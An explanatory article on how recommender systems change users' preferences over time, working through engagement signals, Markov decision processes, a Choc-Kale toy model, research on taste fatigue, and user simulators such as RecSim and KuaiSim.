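# Recommender systems that shift user preferences over time

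## What a recommender optimises and how users change

A recommender scores items for a particular user and selects which to show and in what order. Recommenders fill YouTube's home page, social network feeds, the automatic playlists of music services and the product suggestions in online shops. Unlike a search engine, a recommender needs no query. This makes it useful largely because people can't search for a song or a news event they have never heard of. It also means that software determines much of what people come across.

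For most of the field's history, researchers took users' tastes as given, estimated them from past behaviour and then found items to match. *RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019), a paper introducing a simulator for recommender research, describes the users in this traditional work as "static". Real users' tastes change. Someone who sees a lot of one kind of video may come to like it more or get sick of it, and the recommender will then be choosing for a somewhat different person. A recommender that takes such changes into account can lead users to content that serves them better. The same ability can also make users more likely to stay and return, whether or not they benefit. The question is how far anyone can build a recommender that does the first without the second.

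### One visit to a video feed

When a viewer opens a short-video app, the app sends the company's servers a request with information such as the viewer's past viewing and the time of day. The catalogue may hold billions of videos, too many to score carefully, so a first stage, called retrieval, uses fast, rough filters to select a few hundred or a few thousand plausible candidates. A second stage, ranking, scores each candidate with a more computationally demanding model. A last stage often reorders the top-scoring candidates as a group, for instance to keep five clips on one topic from appearing in a row. *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) describes a working pipeline of this kind, in which the final reordering happens on the viewer's device.

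The company builds its objective into the ranking stage. A model predicts how likely the viewer is to respond to each video in each of several ways, and a formula combines these predictions into one score. The social network X published the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and the feed uses this common design. As X describes it, the system collects posts from accounts the user follows and from the wider network, a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's chatbots) predicts the probability of each kind of engagement, and the final score is a weighted combination of those probabilities.

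The weights affect the ranking as much as the predictions do. In an invented example, a model predicts a 30% chance that a viewer finishes one video and a 2% chance that they like it. For a second video, the figures are 45% and 0.2%. If a finished video counts 1 and a like counts 10, the first video scores 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 and the second scores 0.45 + 0.02 = 0.47, so the first ranks higher. With the same viewer and videos, halving the weight on likes puts the second video ahead, 0.46 to 0.40.

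The viewer then sees a slate, the set of items on show at one time. On a home page the slate might be a dozen thumbnails to choose from. In a full-screen feed it is a single video, which the viewer can watch or swipe past. Our passenger watches one clip to the end, swipes past two, likes the fourth and closes the app at her stop. The app logs all of it, and the logs become training data. *PROMISE* (2026) tests a new recommendation model at Kuaishou, one of the world's largest short-video platforms, and describes training by "online learning", in which the model keeps updating on real user logs as they come in.

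The logs in this loop contain responses only to videos that an earlier version of the recommender showed. If those videos changed a viewer's tastes, the new data reflect the changed tastes. The model will fit these tastes well, but the data don't record that they are new or what part the feed played in producing them.

### What the logs measure

Engagement means the behaviour recorded in those logs, such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares and return visits. Designers use these signals because they expect them to track something worthwhile. The signals are also plentiful, since all viewers generate watch time but rarely fill in satisfaction surveys.

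Engagement is only loosely linked to an item's worth to the user, though. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a person may reply to a post out of anger, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. A user may click only because the title gave too little away. An explicit like is better evidence of worth than a click, but no single signal amounts to the user saying that the item was good for them.

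Video feeds make the problem worse because the viewer has to do so little. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, describe it from inside YouTube Shorts, Google's short-video feed. A viewer may keep watching because she enjoys a video or because she is watching passively. She may stop early because she dislikes it, got what she wanted quickly, or was looking for something else. Watch time is also hard to compare across videos of different lengths, since twenty seconds is all of a twenty-second clip but only a ninth of a three-minute one. Measuring the share watched instead tends to favour short clips.

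Their remedy is to split the prediction in two. One part of the model predicts as much of the behaviour as it can from only the video's length, the viewer's general habits and the context of the session. A second part accounts for the remainder, which the engineers treat as better evidence of preference. They divide this remainder into how much the viewer consumed, how actively she responded, and whether the response was positive or negative. They leave how actively she responded out of the score that ranks videos, reasoning that the strength of a reaction alone doesn't show whether she liked the video. In live tests on Shorts, the new model raised a primary measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. That is a real gain in estimating the viewer's preference, but only for one viewing of one video. Chang and colleagues say explicitly that their "latent value" does not represent long-term value to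 the user, and a feed could improve on their measure while shifting its viewers' tastes in any direction.

Platforms have commercial reasons to stay with short-term signals. *Better Feeds*, a report by an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), notes that clicks, likes and views this week or this quarter suit companies that sell advertising, and that these companies reward product teams for quick gains in usage. The report limits this criticism to "some platforms", which seems right. Many rankings also include signals other than engagement, such as the credibility of a source.

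### Behaviour, tastes and beliefs

A user's behaviour depends on what researchers call their latent state, the facts about them that the recommender cannot observe directly, such as interests, satisfaction, mood and beliefs. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites separate earlier studies to show that changes in what people see can affect their behaviour, moods, beliefs and preferences. It is useful to distinguish these effects because they are not separated in the logs.

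A woman who watched no videos about home solar panels in January might watch ten a week by June for any of three reasons. The feed may now offer more of them, and she watches what it offers. In that case only her behaviour has changed, and she would return to her old viewing if she got January's feed back. Or she may have come to enjoy the subject, so that she would now choose a solar video over the gardening clips she used to prefer. Or a few of the videos may have convinced her that panels would pay for themselves in four years, and she is researching a purchase. She has then formed a new belief, perhaps a false one, and will stop watching once she has bought the panels or checked the sums. Her watch history could look identical in all three cases. More than one explanation can also apply, since people often grow fond of a subject they first looked into for practical reasons.

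A preference shift, the second kind of change, is a change in the user's tastes or interests over time, whatever its cause or merit. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers and each item as a matching list. They multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results to get the item's value to that user. For example, suppose a viewer's preferences are 0.8 for cooking and 0.1 for football. A pure football clip, with 0 for cooking and 1 for football, is then worth 0.1 to him. If his preferences six months later are 0.8 and 0.5, the same clip is worth 0.5, and his preferences have shifted. The calculation does not include the cause of the shift. He may have had a friend with season tickets or a feed full of goals, and people's tastes also drift without any recommender.

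### The user as an environment

To reason about a ranker whose choices change the user, researchers use the Markov decision process, a framework from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, describes a version of the framework in which an agent and an environment interact in steps. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The agent then receives a number, called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. Transition probabilities specify how likely each new state is, given the old state and the action. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

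Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, a paper from Google and YouTube, apply this to recommendation as follows.

| Part of the framework | In a recommender |
|---|---|
| Agent | The recommender |
| Environment | The user, plus outside circumstances such as the time of day |
| State | The user's attributes and declared interests, what the recommender has shown and how the user responded |
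| Action | The slate |
| Reward | The degree of engagement with whatever the user picks, which may be nothing |
| Transition | How the user's state changes afterwards |

The textbook's rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. A viewer's tastes are therefore part of the environment, because a recommender can influence them but cannot set them. Preference shifts enter the model through the transition row. In a model with static users, tonight's slate has no effect on tomorrow's tastes. If the transition probabilities depend on the slate, choosing what to show also determines, to some degree, what the viewer's tastes will be later.

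The reward also lies outside the agent, since the designers choose it, and the textbook warns against choosing it badly. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces rather than for winning may find ways to capture pieces and still lose the game. Similarly, a recommender rewarded for engagement may find ways to increase it without doing its users the good it is supposed to do.

The recommender never observes the user's full state, only the traces in the logs, so a partially observable Markov decision process is a better description. In this model, the agent receives only observations that depend on the environment's true state, and must act on the history of those observations or on a running estimate of the state. The observations can be very noisy. A listener may switch off a song because she dislikes it or, in an example from Ie and colleagues' simulator paper, because somebody rang the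 doorbell.

Because a recommender only partially observes a viewer's preferences, it can make sense to show her an item just to learn from her response, such as a single pottery video if she has never seen one, even though she will probably swipe past it. Partial observation also makes it harder to tell whether her preferences have changed. When the estimate of her interest in pottery rises, her interest may have grown, or the recommender may only have detected a taste she has had for years.

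### Counting later rewards

When a process produces a reward at each step, the designer has to decide how much later rewards count. Designers usually do this with a discount factor, γ (gamma), which is a number from 0 to 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. With a reward of 1 at every step, a discount factor of 0 gives a total of 1 + 0 + 0 + … = 1, while a factor of 0.9 gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

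*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) presents the discount factor as a way to balance short-term and long-term decisions, which designers should tune to the setting. The length of a step determines how much time a given value covers. At 0.9, a reward fifty steps later keeps about half a percent of its weight. If each step is a 30-second video, fifty steps take 25 minutes, so a ranker with that factor gives practically no weight to rewards a day later, though some changes in users take months to show.

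With the discount factor in place, long-term value has an exact meaning. It is the expected discounted sum of rewards after showing an item, or a slate, in a given user state, and researchers also call it the Q-value. For a slate A and a user in state s, Ie and colleagues write it as

Q(s, A) = R(s, A) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, A) · V(s′)

The first term, R, is the expected immediate engagement. In the second, P is the probability that the user ends up in state s′ after seeing the slate, V is the value of having a user in that state, and the sum runs over all possible next states. V depends on what the recommender does from then on, so the same change in a user can have a high value under one ranker and a low value under another. V also counts only rewards. If the reward is engagement, a state has a high value when users in it engage a lot, and the formula has no separate term for whether they are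 better off there.

When γ is 0, the second term vanishes and the ranking is myopic, meaning that it orders items by the expected response to the next item alone. This is the simplest case and was long the usual one; in 2019 Ie and colleagues wrote that practical recommenders largely worked this way. Long-horizon ranking, with γ above 0, orders items by the expected sum of present and future responses. "Myopic" describes only the scoring rule. A myopic ranker also changes its users, and Carroll and colleagues warn that it can do so in systematically undesirable ways, but it does not factor those changes into its choice of the next video.

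## A two-item example of what short-sighted ranking misses

A simple model shows how much a myopic ranker can lose by ignoring how its choices change the user. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, a 2019 Google paper by Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, describes a service with only two kinds of item. Chocolate (Choc) engages the user strongly now but lowers her satisfaction with the service. Kale engages her less but raises her satisfaction. Choc stands for provocative or distracting content, and Kale for higher-quality content, which the researchers define as content that keeps people using the service in the long run. They built the model mainly to study how a ranker learns from noisy data, but the arithmetic here starts without noise.

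### The equations

The model keeps a running balance of what the user has seen, called exposure and written p. After each item, the old balance shrinks by a tenth and the new item moves it up or down by 1:

- after Kale, p becomes 0.9p + 1
- after Choc, p becomes 0.9p − 1

Because of the shrinking, an item from ten steps back counts about a third as much as the latest one, and p always stays between −10 and 10.

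Satisfaction, s, depends on exposure through an S-shaped curve:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25p))

A new user with p = 0 has a satisfaction of 0.5. At the two extremes of exposure, satisfaction is about 0.92 and 0.08. The curve is steepest in the middle, so a single item matters most to a user who has no strong opinion of the service yet.

Expected engagement is 8s for Choc and 2s for Kale. The units are arbitrary and could be minutes of viewing. Individual responses vary around these averages, but this doesn't affect the sums below.

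For the new user, Choc brings 4 minutes and Kale brings 1. If the ranker shows Choc first, satisfaction falls to 0.44 and a second Choc would bring 3.5 minutes. If it shows Kale first, satisfaction rises to 0.56 and the next Choc would bring 4.5 minutes. The first item therefore changes the value of the second by one minute, which a myopic ranker ignores.

### Why better prediction does not help

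A myopic ranker compares 8s with 2s, where s is the user's satisfaction. Because s is always above zero, Choc scores four times as high whatever the value of s, so the ranking doesn't depend on it. Even with a perfect measurement of each user's satisfaction and a perfect formula for her next response, the ranker would still show Choc every time.

Better prediction of the next response can't correct this error, because the ranker already predicts that response correctly. In a real catalogue, better prediction does help to find the clips that a viewer will enjoy among thousands that she won't.

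The usual checks wouldn't reveal the problem either. After a long run of Choc, the user's satisfaction is near 0.08. The ranker correctly forecasts 0.61 minutes for Choc and 0.15 for Kale, and shows Choc. Anyone who had followed her from the start would see that her engagement had dropped from 4 minutes to 0.61. But if every user has been shown the same items, the logs provide no comparison, and the drop could just as easily be due to a rival app or the end of the school holidays. The ranker also lowered her satisfaction without being rewarded for doing so.

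### What each diet earns in the long run

If the ranker shows only Choc, exposure settles at the value the update leaves unchanged. Solving p = 0.9p − 1 gives p = −10. Satisfaction is then 1 / (1 + e^2.5) = 0.076, and engagement is 8 × 0.076 = 0.61 per step. If the ranker shows only Kale, p settles at 10, satisfaction at 0.924 and engagement at 2 × 0.924 = 1.85 per step. Kale loses every comparison with Choc, but always showing Kale produces about three times as much engagement as always showing Choc.

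Let q be the share of Choc in a mixture. The average push on exposure is 1 − 2q per step, so p stays near 10(1 − 2q), and the average item earns (2 + 6q) × s. The following figures ignore the small fluctuations within each cycle.

| Share of Choc | Long-run satisfaction | Engagement per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1.85 |
| One in five | 0.82 | 2.62 |
| One in three | 0.70 | 2.79 |
| One in two | 0.50 | 2.50 |
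| Two in three | 0.30 | 1.82 |
| All | 0.08 | 0.61 |

The best fixed share of Choc is almost exactly one in three. Following the cycle of Kale, Kale, Choc step by step gives a slightly higher figure, 2.86, because each Choc comes just after two Kales have raised satisfaction to its peak.

Showing only Kale does badly because, near the top of the S-curve, more Kale adds very little satisfaction, and the ranker never shows Choc, which would turn the satisfaction already built up into viewing time. Showing only Kale produces hardly more viewing time than showing two Chocs in every three items.

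"Best" here means best for engagement. A ranker that maximised only the user's satisfaction would show all Kale and keep her at 0.92, while the engagement-maximising mixture keeps her at 0.70. Even in this model, where looking ahead helps the user a great deal, maximising engagement does not maximise her satisfaction.

A ranker that can observe satisfaction can use it to choose each item instead of following a fixed ratio. Mladenov and colleagues computed the long-term value of each item at each level of satisfaction and found that Kale was the better choice when satisfaction was low, while Choc was better above a certain level. The ranker therefore uses Kale to raise satisfaction before it shows Choc. In the version that Ie and colleagues include with their simulator, items lie on a continuous scale from pure chocolate to pure kale, so a video can be a mix of the two.

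### How far ahead the ranker must look

For the new user, whose satisfaction is 0.5, showing Kale instead of Choc loses 3 minutes now. To find out when that loss is worthwhile, we can assume that the ranker will show Choc at every later step, whichever item it picks today. If showing Kale once is worthwhile even then, always showing Choc can't be the best policy.

Today's Kale leaves exposure 2 points higher than today's Choc would. That gap shrinks by a tenth at each step, and the run of Choc moves the user down to the flatter part of the curve, so the extra engagement at the following steps is 0.99, 0.88, 0.76, 0.65 and so on. The first four gains add up to 3.29, so a ranker that counted the next four responses in full would already choose Kale.

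With a discount factor γ, the ranker chooses Kale if

0.99γ + 0.88γ² + 0.76γ³ + 0.65γ⁴ + … > 3

At a discount factor of 0.8, the left side is about 2.6 and the ranker shows Choc. At 0.9, it is about 3.9 and the ranker shows Kale. The switch happens near 0.84, where the weights on present and future rewards add up to 1/(1 − 0.84), or about the weight of six undiscounted steps.

The threshold depends on where the user starts. If the all-Choc diet has already worn a user down, showing her Kale loses only 0.46 minutes, because she barely responds to anything, and a factor of about 0.61 is enough. For a user at the top of the scale, showing Kale loses 5.5 minutes, and the factor must be at least about 0.98.

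The threshold also depends on how fast people change. If exposure fades by one hundredth per step instead of one tenth, and each item has a tenth of its former effect on satisfaction, the long-run figures in the table stay the same, but the new user's threshold rises from 0.84 to about 0.98, a horizon of about fifty steps. When recommendations change people more slowly, a ranker needs a longer horizon to account for those changes.

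This matters for testing as well as for ranking. Suppose a trial gives one group of new users only Choc and another only Kale. After eight items, the Choc group has watched for 21 minutes and the Kale group for 11. From the ninth item on, each Kale adds more watch time than each Choc, but the Kale group's total doesn't pass the Choc group's until the 24th. A company that stopped the trial after twenty items would pick Choc, even though its measurements were all accurate.

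### If Kale did not raise later engagement

All of this follows from the assumption that the item with the weaker response today strengthens later responses. If Choc instead adds 1 to exposure and Kale subtracts 1, with everything else unchanged, always showing Choc yields 8 × 0.924 = 7.39 per step, against 0.15 for always showing Kale. Choc then gets the better response today and also improves every later response, so a long-horizon ranker with any discount factor will show only Choc, just as the myopic ranker does.

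The reversed version is plausible. The modellers call s "satisfaction", but in the equations it is only a number that multiplies engagement, so it could equally stand for habit. A feed of cliffhangers might leave a viewer no happier but quicker to open the app the next morning, and the ranker would treat this rise in s exactly as it treated the rise from Kale. It showed Kale two times in three because doing so increased engagement over time. Extending a ranker's horizon leads users to better content only where better content also brings more engagement later, and that depends on how people respond to the content, whatever the discount factor.

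Mladenov and colleagues cite some evidence for their version of the assumption. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) found that the quality and number of ads changed people's willingness to click on ads over several months, and that good ads made them more willing. This evidence comes from one setting, and people may learn more easily from an ad that wastes their time than from a video that does.

### When the favourite goes stale

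In the Choc-Kale model, an item always has the same effect on the user, so the hundredth Kale raises exposure by as much as the first. Samsun Knight drops that assumption in "Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste" (*Journal of Cultural Economics*, 2026). His own account of the paper, *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, starts from the experience of tiring of a song you loved after hearing it too often. Enjoyment of a style rises over the first encounters as the listener learns to appreciate it, peaks, and then falls as the style becomes stale, but it recovers after a break.

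Listeners therefore respond poorly to an unfamiliar genre at first and better later, as with Kale, while a favourite can become boring through repetition alone. This makes engagement hard to interpret, because a weak response may mean that the music is bad or that the listener hasn't heard enough of it yet, and a strong one may reflect quality or just familiarity.

Knight describes two ways a recommender or a human curator can go wrong. The first is myopia, as in the Choc-Kale example. Even a platform with a perfect model of the familiarity curve will drop new styles too early if it judges them over weeks or months, because tastes take years to form. He calls the second causal misspecification: the platform treats engagement as a measure of fixed quality and doesn't account for how its own past recommendations helped produce it. A longer horizon alone wouldn't fix this second error, because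 a ranker that treats tastes as fixed wouldn't predict that continued exposure could raise engagement.

The misspecified platform can end up in what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, where its beliefs fit all the data that its own behaviour generates. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, describes a case from the paper in which the recommender alternates between two items. It plays the good one until the user is tired of it, then shows the mediocre one just often enough to confirm that it's mediocre. Its predictions are right each time, but it never gives the good item a long break, so it never learns that one would make the item enjoyable again. Knight proves that such a recommender's rate of exploration, meaning how often it tries something unfamiliar, eventually falls to zero.

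Knight also simulated the model a thousand times with errors added to the recommender's predictions. The most surprising result was that moderate errors raised users' long-run enjoyment, because they gave users a break from overplayed items and a chance to grow to like unfamiliar ones. Large enough errors did harm because the recommender lost too much information about what users liked.

The Choc-Kale model behaves the same way. A myopic ranker that picked the wrong item at random one time in ten would earn about 0.9 per step instead of 0.61, and one that chose between the two items with equal probability would earn 2.5. But errors help there only because the wrong item is always Kale. Most videos in a real catalogue are neither Choc nor Kale to a given viewer and simply don't interest her, so random errors would mostly show her those. Knight's practical advice is therefore more careful than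 his title. He wants platforms to judge content over longer periods, track how familiar each user already is with a style, and commit to more exploration than a single test would justify.

His evidence is theoretical. The paper has no human participants, and its real-world examples are suggestive at best. He argues that a modern recommender would have buried hip-hop in 1978 because listeners used to disco and funk would have responded poorly, but this can't be tested. He also attributes the declining popularity of Marvel's superhero films to overexposure. He insists that the films themselves hadn't changed, which many filmgoers would dispute.

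The rise and fall of enjoyment has better support. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), a study of repeated listening to music, cites a review in which 50 of 57 experiments on repeated exposure fitted an inverted U or a segment of one. A curve that only rises or only falls counts as a segment, so many different results would fit, which makes this support weaker than it first looks.

Data from online services also suggest that people tire of things sooner than platforms might think. *Simpson's Paradox in Behavioral Curves* (Zhou, 2026) analysed 3.3 million users of Goodreads, a site where readers log and rate books. Individual readers' engagement peaked at around 11 exposures, while the curve for all readers together peaked at around 34. Zhou attributes the gap to survival bias. People who lose interest drop out, so the average at high exposure comes from the enthusiasts who remain. Goodreads readers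 mostly choose their own books, so the study doesn't directly test how a recommender affects them. Still, a platform that relied on the combined curve would keep promoting a genre to a typical reader long after that reader's interest had peaked.

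## How simulators represent a user whose interests change

With the Choc-Kale equations, one can calculate how the same user would have changed under a different sequence of recommendations. A platform can't do this from its logs, because each user received only one sequence. Researchers comparing rankers over long periods therefore often use simulated users, and their results depend heavily on the rule they choose for how those users change.

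### Why logs are not enough

Suppose a log records the twenty videos an old ranker showed a viewer and how she responded to each, and a new ranker would have picked a different third video. If that video had changed her interests at all, her later responses would have been different too. From the third video on, the log does not reliably show how she would have responded under the new ranker.

Importance weighting is a partial remedy. It gives extra weight to logged sessions that the new ranker would have been likely to produce, so it works only if the logs contain such sessions. If the old ranker had chosen between Choc and Kale by tossing a coin, about one user in a million would have received twenty Kales in a row. A myopic ranker always shows Choc, so its logs would contain no such user. Ie and colleagues raise this problem in their simulator paper. Most platforms' data come from rankers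 built for immediate engagement, which rarely make the choices a long-horizon ranker would.

A live experiment avoids the problem by randomly assigning real people to different rankers. But it has to run until people have had time to change, and it exposes participants to any bad effects of the new ranker. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), from Kuaishou and the City University of Hong Kong, add in *KuaiSim* that a half-trained recommender annoys its users, whose responses then make poor training data.

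Even a well-run live experiment would show researchers only how users behave. *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024) calls it unrealistic to obtain users' true internal preferences as they change. In a simulation, the researcher sets those preferences, can read them at any step, and can rerun the same user with a different ranker. But the researcher also has to specify the rule by which the preferences change.

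### The parts of RecSim

RecSim, which Google Research open-sourced in 2019, is a kit for building simulated users and the items they choose from. That same year, Ie and colleagues proposed SlateQ, a method for long-horizon ranking of slates, which was tested in RecSim's best-known environment.

The document model generates the items, all of which RecSim calls documents. In the SlateQ experiments, every item has a quality score and one of 20 topics. Average quality is high in six topics and low in the other fourteen. The user model represents each new user as a list of 20 interests, one per topic, drawn at random between −1 (completely uninterested) and 1 (fully interested).

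The choice model gives the probability that a user picks each item on a slate. Users can see an item's topic before they choose, but they discover its quality only by consuming it. The transition model then updates the user's state by adjusting their interest in the topic and reducing their remaining time budget. The session ends when the budget runs out.

The simulator connects these parts in a loop of six steps:

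1. The simulator gets the user's current state from the user model and a set of candidate items from the document model.
2. It passes the candidates to the recommender, along with whatever part of the user's state the recommender may observe.
3. The recommender returns a slate.
4. The simulator gives the slate and the user's full state, hidden parts included, to the choice model.
5. The choice model picks an item, or nothing, and generates a response such as watch time.
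6. The simulator sends the response to the user model, which updates the user's state, and to the recommender, which can learn from it.

RecSim lets developers decide how much information about the user to hide from the recommender. In the SlateQ experiments, the recommender chooses three of ten candidates at each step. Ie and colleagues let it see every user's interests exactly, so it never had to infer them from noisy clicks. RecSim also simulates each user separately, so users don't recommend videos to friends or take up hobbies because others have.

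### Which item the user picks

The usual choice model is the conditional logit, which economists have long used to study how people choose between products. Each item j on a slate A has a utility u for the user, and the probability that she picks it is

P(j | A) = e^(u_j) / Σ e^(u_k)

where the sum runs over everything on the slate. RecSim adds a null item, which stands for picking nothing.

Take a slate with one video each on gardening, history and football, for a user whose interests in them are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5. If the null item has a utility of 0, the calculation is:

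| Option | Utility | e^utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.6 | 1.82 | 39% |
| History | 0.2 | 1.22 | 26% |
| Football | −0.5 | 0.61 | 13% |
| Nothing | 0 | 1.00 | 22% |

The simulated user dislikes football but still watches the football clip about one time in eight. Her choice also depends on which other clips are on the slate. If all three were football clips, she would watch one of them 65% of the time, because each clip adds a weight of 0.61 to the total while doing nothing still has a weight of 1. Even if her interest in football fell to −1, the lowest possible value, she would watch one 52% of the time. A researcher who thought this implausible could raise the utility of doing nothing, but would need data on real viewers to know by how much.

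The logit rule also handles near-duplicates badly. If a second, almost identical gardening clip with the same appeal replaces the football clip, the chance that she watches something on gardening rises from 39% to 62%. A real viewer would probably treat the two clips as one option.

Ie and colleagues also tried a cascade model, in which the user goes down the slate from the top and attention falls by 35% with each place. They trained SlateQ on the assumption that users followed the logit rule, then tested it on users who followed the cascade, and it still beat myopic ranking. This is evidence that the result doesn't depend on one choice rule, though the researchers specified both rules themselves.

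### How watching changes an interest

As the SlateQ paper describes it in words, a user's interest I in a topic takes a random step up or down when she consumes an item on that topic. The step is upward with probability (I + 1)/2, so a user at 0.5 has a 75% chance of moving up and a user at −0.5 has a 25% chance. Strong interests, positive or negative, change less than neutral ones and are more likely to grow stronger.

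The formula printed beside this description doesn't match it. With the step parameter of 0.3 used in the experiments, the printed step is

Δ = 0.3 × (1 − |I|) × (−I)

At I = 0 the formula gives no change, although neutral interests should change most. At I = 0.5 it gives −0.075, so the "upward" step, which has a 75% chance, lowers the user's interest to 0.425. The same formula appears in the simulator paper.

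Garg, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Batch-Constrained Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Session-based Recommendation*, trained recommenders in the released RecSim environment at its default settings, and they wrote out its update rule. Their version ends in (1 − I) instead of (−I):

Δ = 0.3 × (1 − |I|) × (1 − I)

This step is never negative and is larger for a neutral interest than for a strong one, as the description requires. It is the best available account of what the released environment runs. For a user at 0.5, the step is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075, so she moves to 0.575 with probability 75% and to 0.425 with probability 25%.

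| Interest before | Size of step | Chance of rising | If it rises | If it falls | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.057 | 5% | −0.843 | −0.957 | −0.95 |
| −0.5 | 0.225 | 25% | −0.275 | −0.725 | −0.61 |
| 0 | 0.300 | 50% | 0.300 | −0.300 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 75% | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 95% | 0.903 | 0.897 | 0.90 |

The average change is the step times the chance of rising, minus the step times the chance of falling:

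Δ × (I + 1)/2 − Δ × (1 − I)/2 = Δ × I

With these probabilities and any positive step size Δ, the average change has the same sign as the user's current interest. Watching more of a topic therefore tends to strengthen the like or dislike she already has for it.

The extra factor of (1 − I) also makes a dislike of −0.5 deepen, on average, three times as fast as a liking of 0.5 grows. Ie and colleagues describe the update as slightly biased towards increasing interest, but under Garg and colleagues' version, interest tends to increase only in topics the user already likes. For interests spread evenly from −1 to 1, the average change is −0.025.

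The printed formula would produce a very different population of users, because its average change in interest, −0.3 × (1 − |I|) × I², is never positive. These users would tend to lose interest in whatever they watched, so a ranker could hardly lead them to develop a taste for the high-quality topics, which was the point of the experiment.

In the football example, the user's interest starts at −0.5. Under the released rule, it will most likely be −0.725 after she watches one football clip. She would then watch a clip from a slate of three football clips 59% of the time, down from 65%, so the ranker could keep getting views while her dislike grew. A ranker designed to make her enjoy football would have to rely on a chance run of upward steps.

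Sign errors are easy to make in these simulators. According to the text of RecSim's *Developing an Environment* (2019), a tutorial on building Choc-Kale users, consuming Kale raises satisfaction. In the tutorial's code, however, items with a high "kaleness" score lower satisfaction. These items also get the engagement meant for chocolate, so the names might simply have been swapped. But a swap would not explain why the simulated users click most on items with low kaleness, which raise satisfaction in this code. The users are therefore drawn to what is good for them, the opposite of what was intended. As the reversed Choc-Kale example showed, a change of sign can determine whether a long-horizon ranker shows mostly Kale or none.

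### Other rules for changing tastes

Other researchers assume quite different transition models. In *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance*, every click pulls the user towards the item. Her new preferences are 80% of the old ones plus 20% of the item's features, rescaled to a fixed length. Without the rescaling, one football clip would take the user above from −0.5 to −0.2, and a second would take her to 0.04. Under this rule, a ranker can shift almost any user's preferences towards almost any item, provided the user clicks. The simulator limits this with boredom, which sets in when at least five of a user's last ten clicks fall in the same category.

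*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) models effects that psychologists have studied in people, such as mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. When simulated users follow this rule, their preferences drift towards an item that the recommender keeps repeating, even if the recommender shows nothing else and ignores their ratings. In the test environments of *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), repeated exposure to a topic also raises interest in it, but a user who has seen too much of it recently gives it lower ratings.

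In an example supplied with RecSim NG, Google's successor to RecSim, a high-quality item moves the user's interests towards it and a low-quality one moves them away, with some random variation. A disliked topic can therefore become a favourite if the ranker finds good enough examples of it.

If a ranker keeps recommending football to a user who mildly dislikes it, she may come to hate it, come to love it, get bored, or respond to the quality of the clips, depending on the simulator. All four happen to real people, but it is hard to know how often each happens and with what kinds of content.

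### Fitting the simulated user to data

Researchers can choose between rules for how interests change by fitting them to logs. *RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that can calculate how probable a logged sequence of choices is under a given user model. A researcher can then adjust the model's parameters, such as how fast interests change, to make the real logs as probable as possible. Because the logs don't contain interests, the software has to infer them at the same time. The researcher still chooses the form of the model, and the paper's examples use simple, stylised users to demonstrate the tools.

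A transition model fitted to logs is limited by what the old ranker showed. If that ranker showed only Choc, the logs can contain evidence of how Choc affects people but none about Kale. Two models may fit the logs equally well and make completely different predictions about a new ranker, and more data from the old ranker wouldn't determine which is right.

KuaiSim is closer to a real platform. Zhao and colleagues trained its response model on about 1.4 million interactions between 27,000 users and 7,600 videos from KuaiRand, a dataset from the Kuaishou app. The model predicts responses such as clicks and likes from a user's profile and recent history. It also lowers the chance of a positive response when the videos on a slate are too similar, which partly addresses the near-duplicate problem.

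Two further modules determine when the user leaves and when she comes back. Each user starts a session with a certain amount of patience and leaves when it falls below a threshold. The researchers assume that poor recommendations reduce patience faster, and they set the starting amount, the rate of loss and the threshold themselves. However, the printed algorithm subtracts the reward from the user's patience, so unless the reward is really a penalty, users who enjoyed the videos more would leave sooner.

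In KuaiSim, a simulated user's chance of returning the next day depends on their general level of activity, the quality of the recommendations and an overall constant, which Zhao and colleagues tuned to match how long real users stay away. The model is built on the assumption that better recommendations bring people back sooner, so a study of retention in KuaiSim can't serve as evidence for it.

KuaiSim has no separate variable for taste. A user changes only because her history grows longer, and the model predicts that she will do what people with similar histories did. As with the solar-panel videos, the same history can belong to a viewer who likes the subject or to one whose feed offered little else. If their profiles also matched, the model would predict the same next response for both. It could predict the next click very accurately and still be wrong about how a different feed would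 have affected either viewer.

Zhao and colleagues compared KuaiSim with four other simulators and reported that it came closest to the real environment. They also noted that researchers had done little work on how to evaluate simulators. Agreement with logs is a sensible minimum, but it tests simulated users only on the kind of recommendations that real users received.

### Users played by language models

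A newer approach uses a large language model to simulate the user. The researcher gives the model a description of a person and a list of recommendations, and it generates that person's choice, often with reasons. SUBER, a 2024 environment for film and book recommendation, works this way. This is appealing because a language model already contains a good deal of information about films, books and people, whereas a RecSim user consists of a few numbers.

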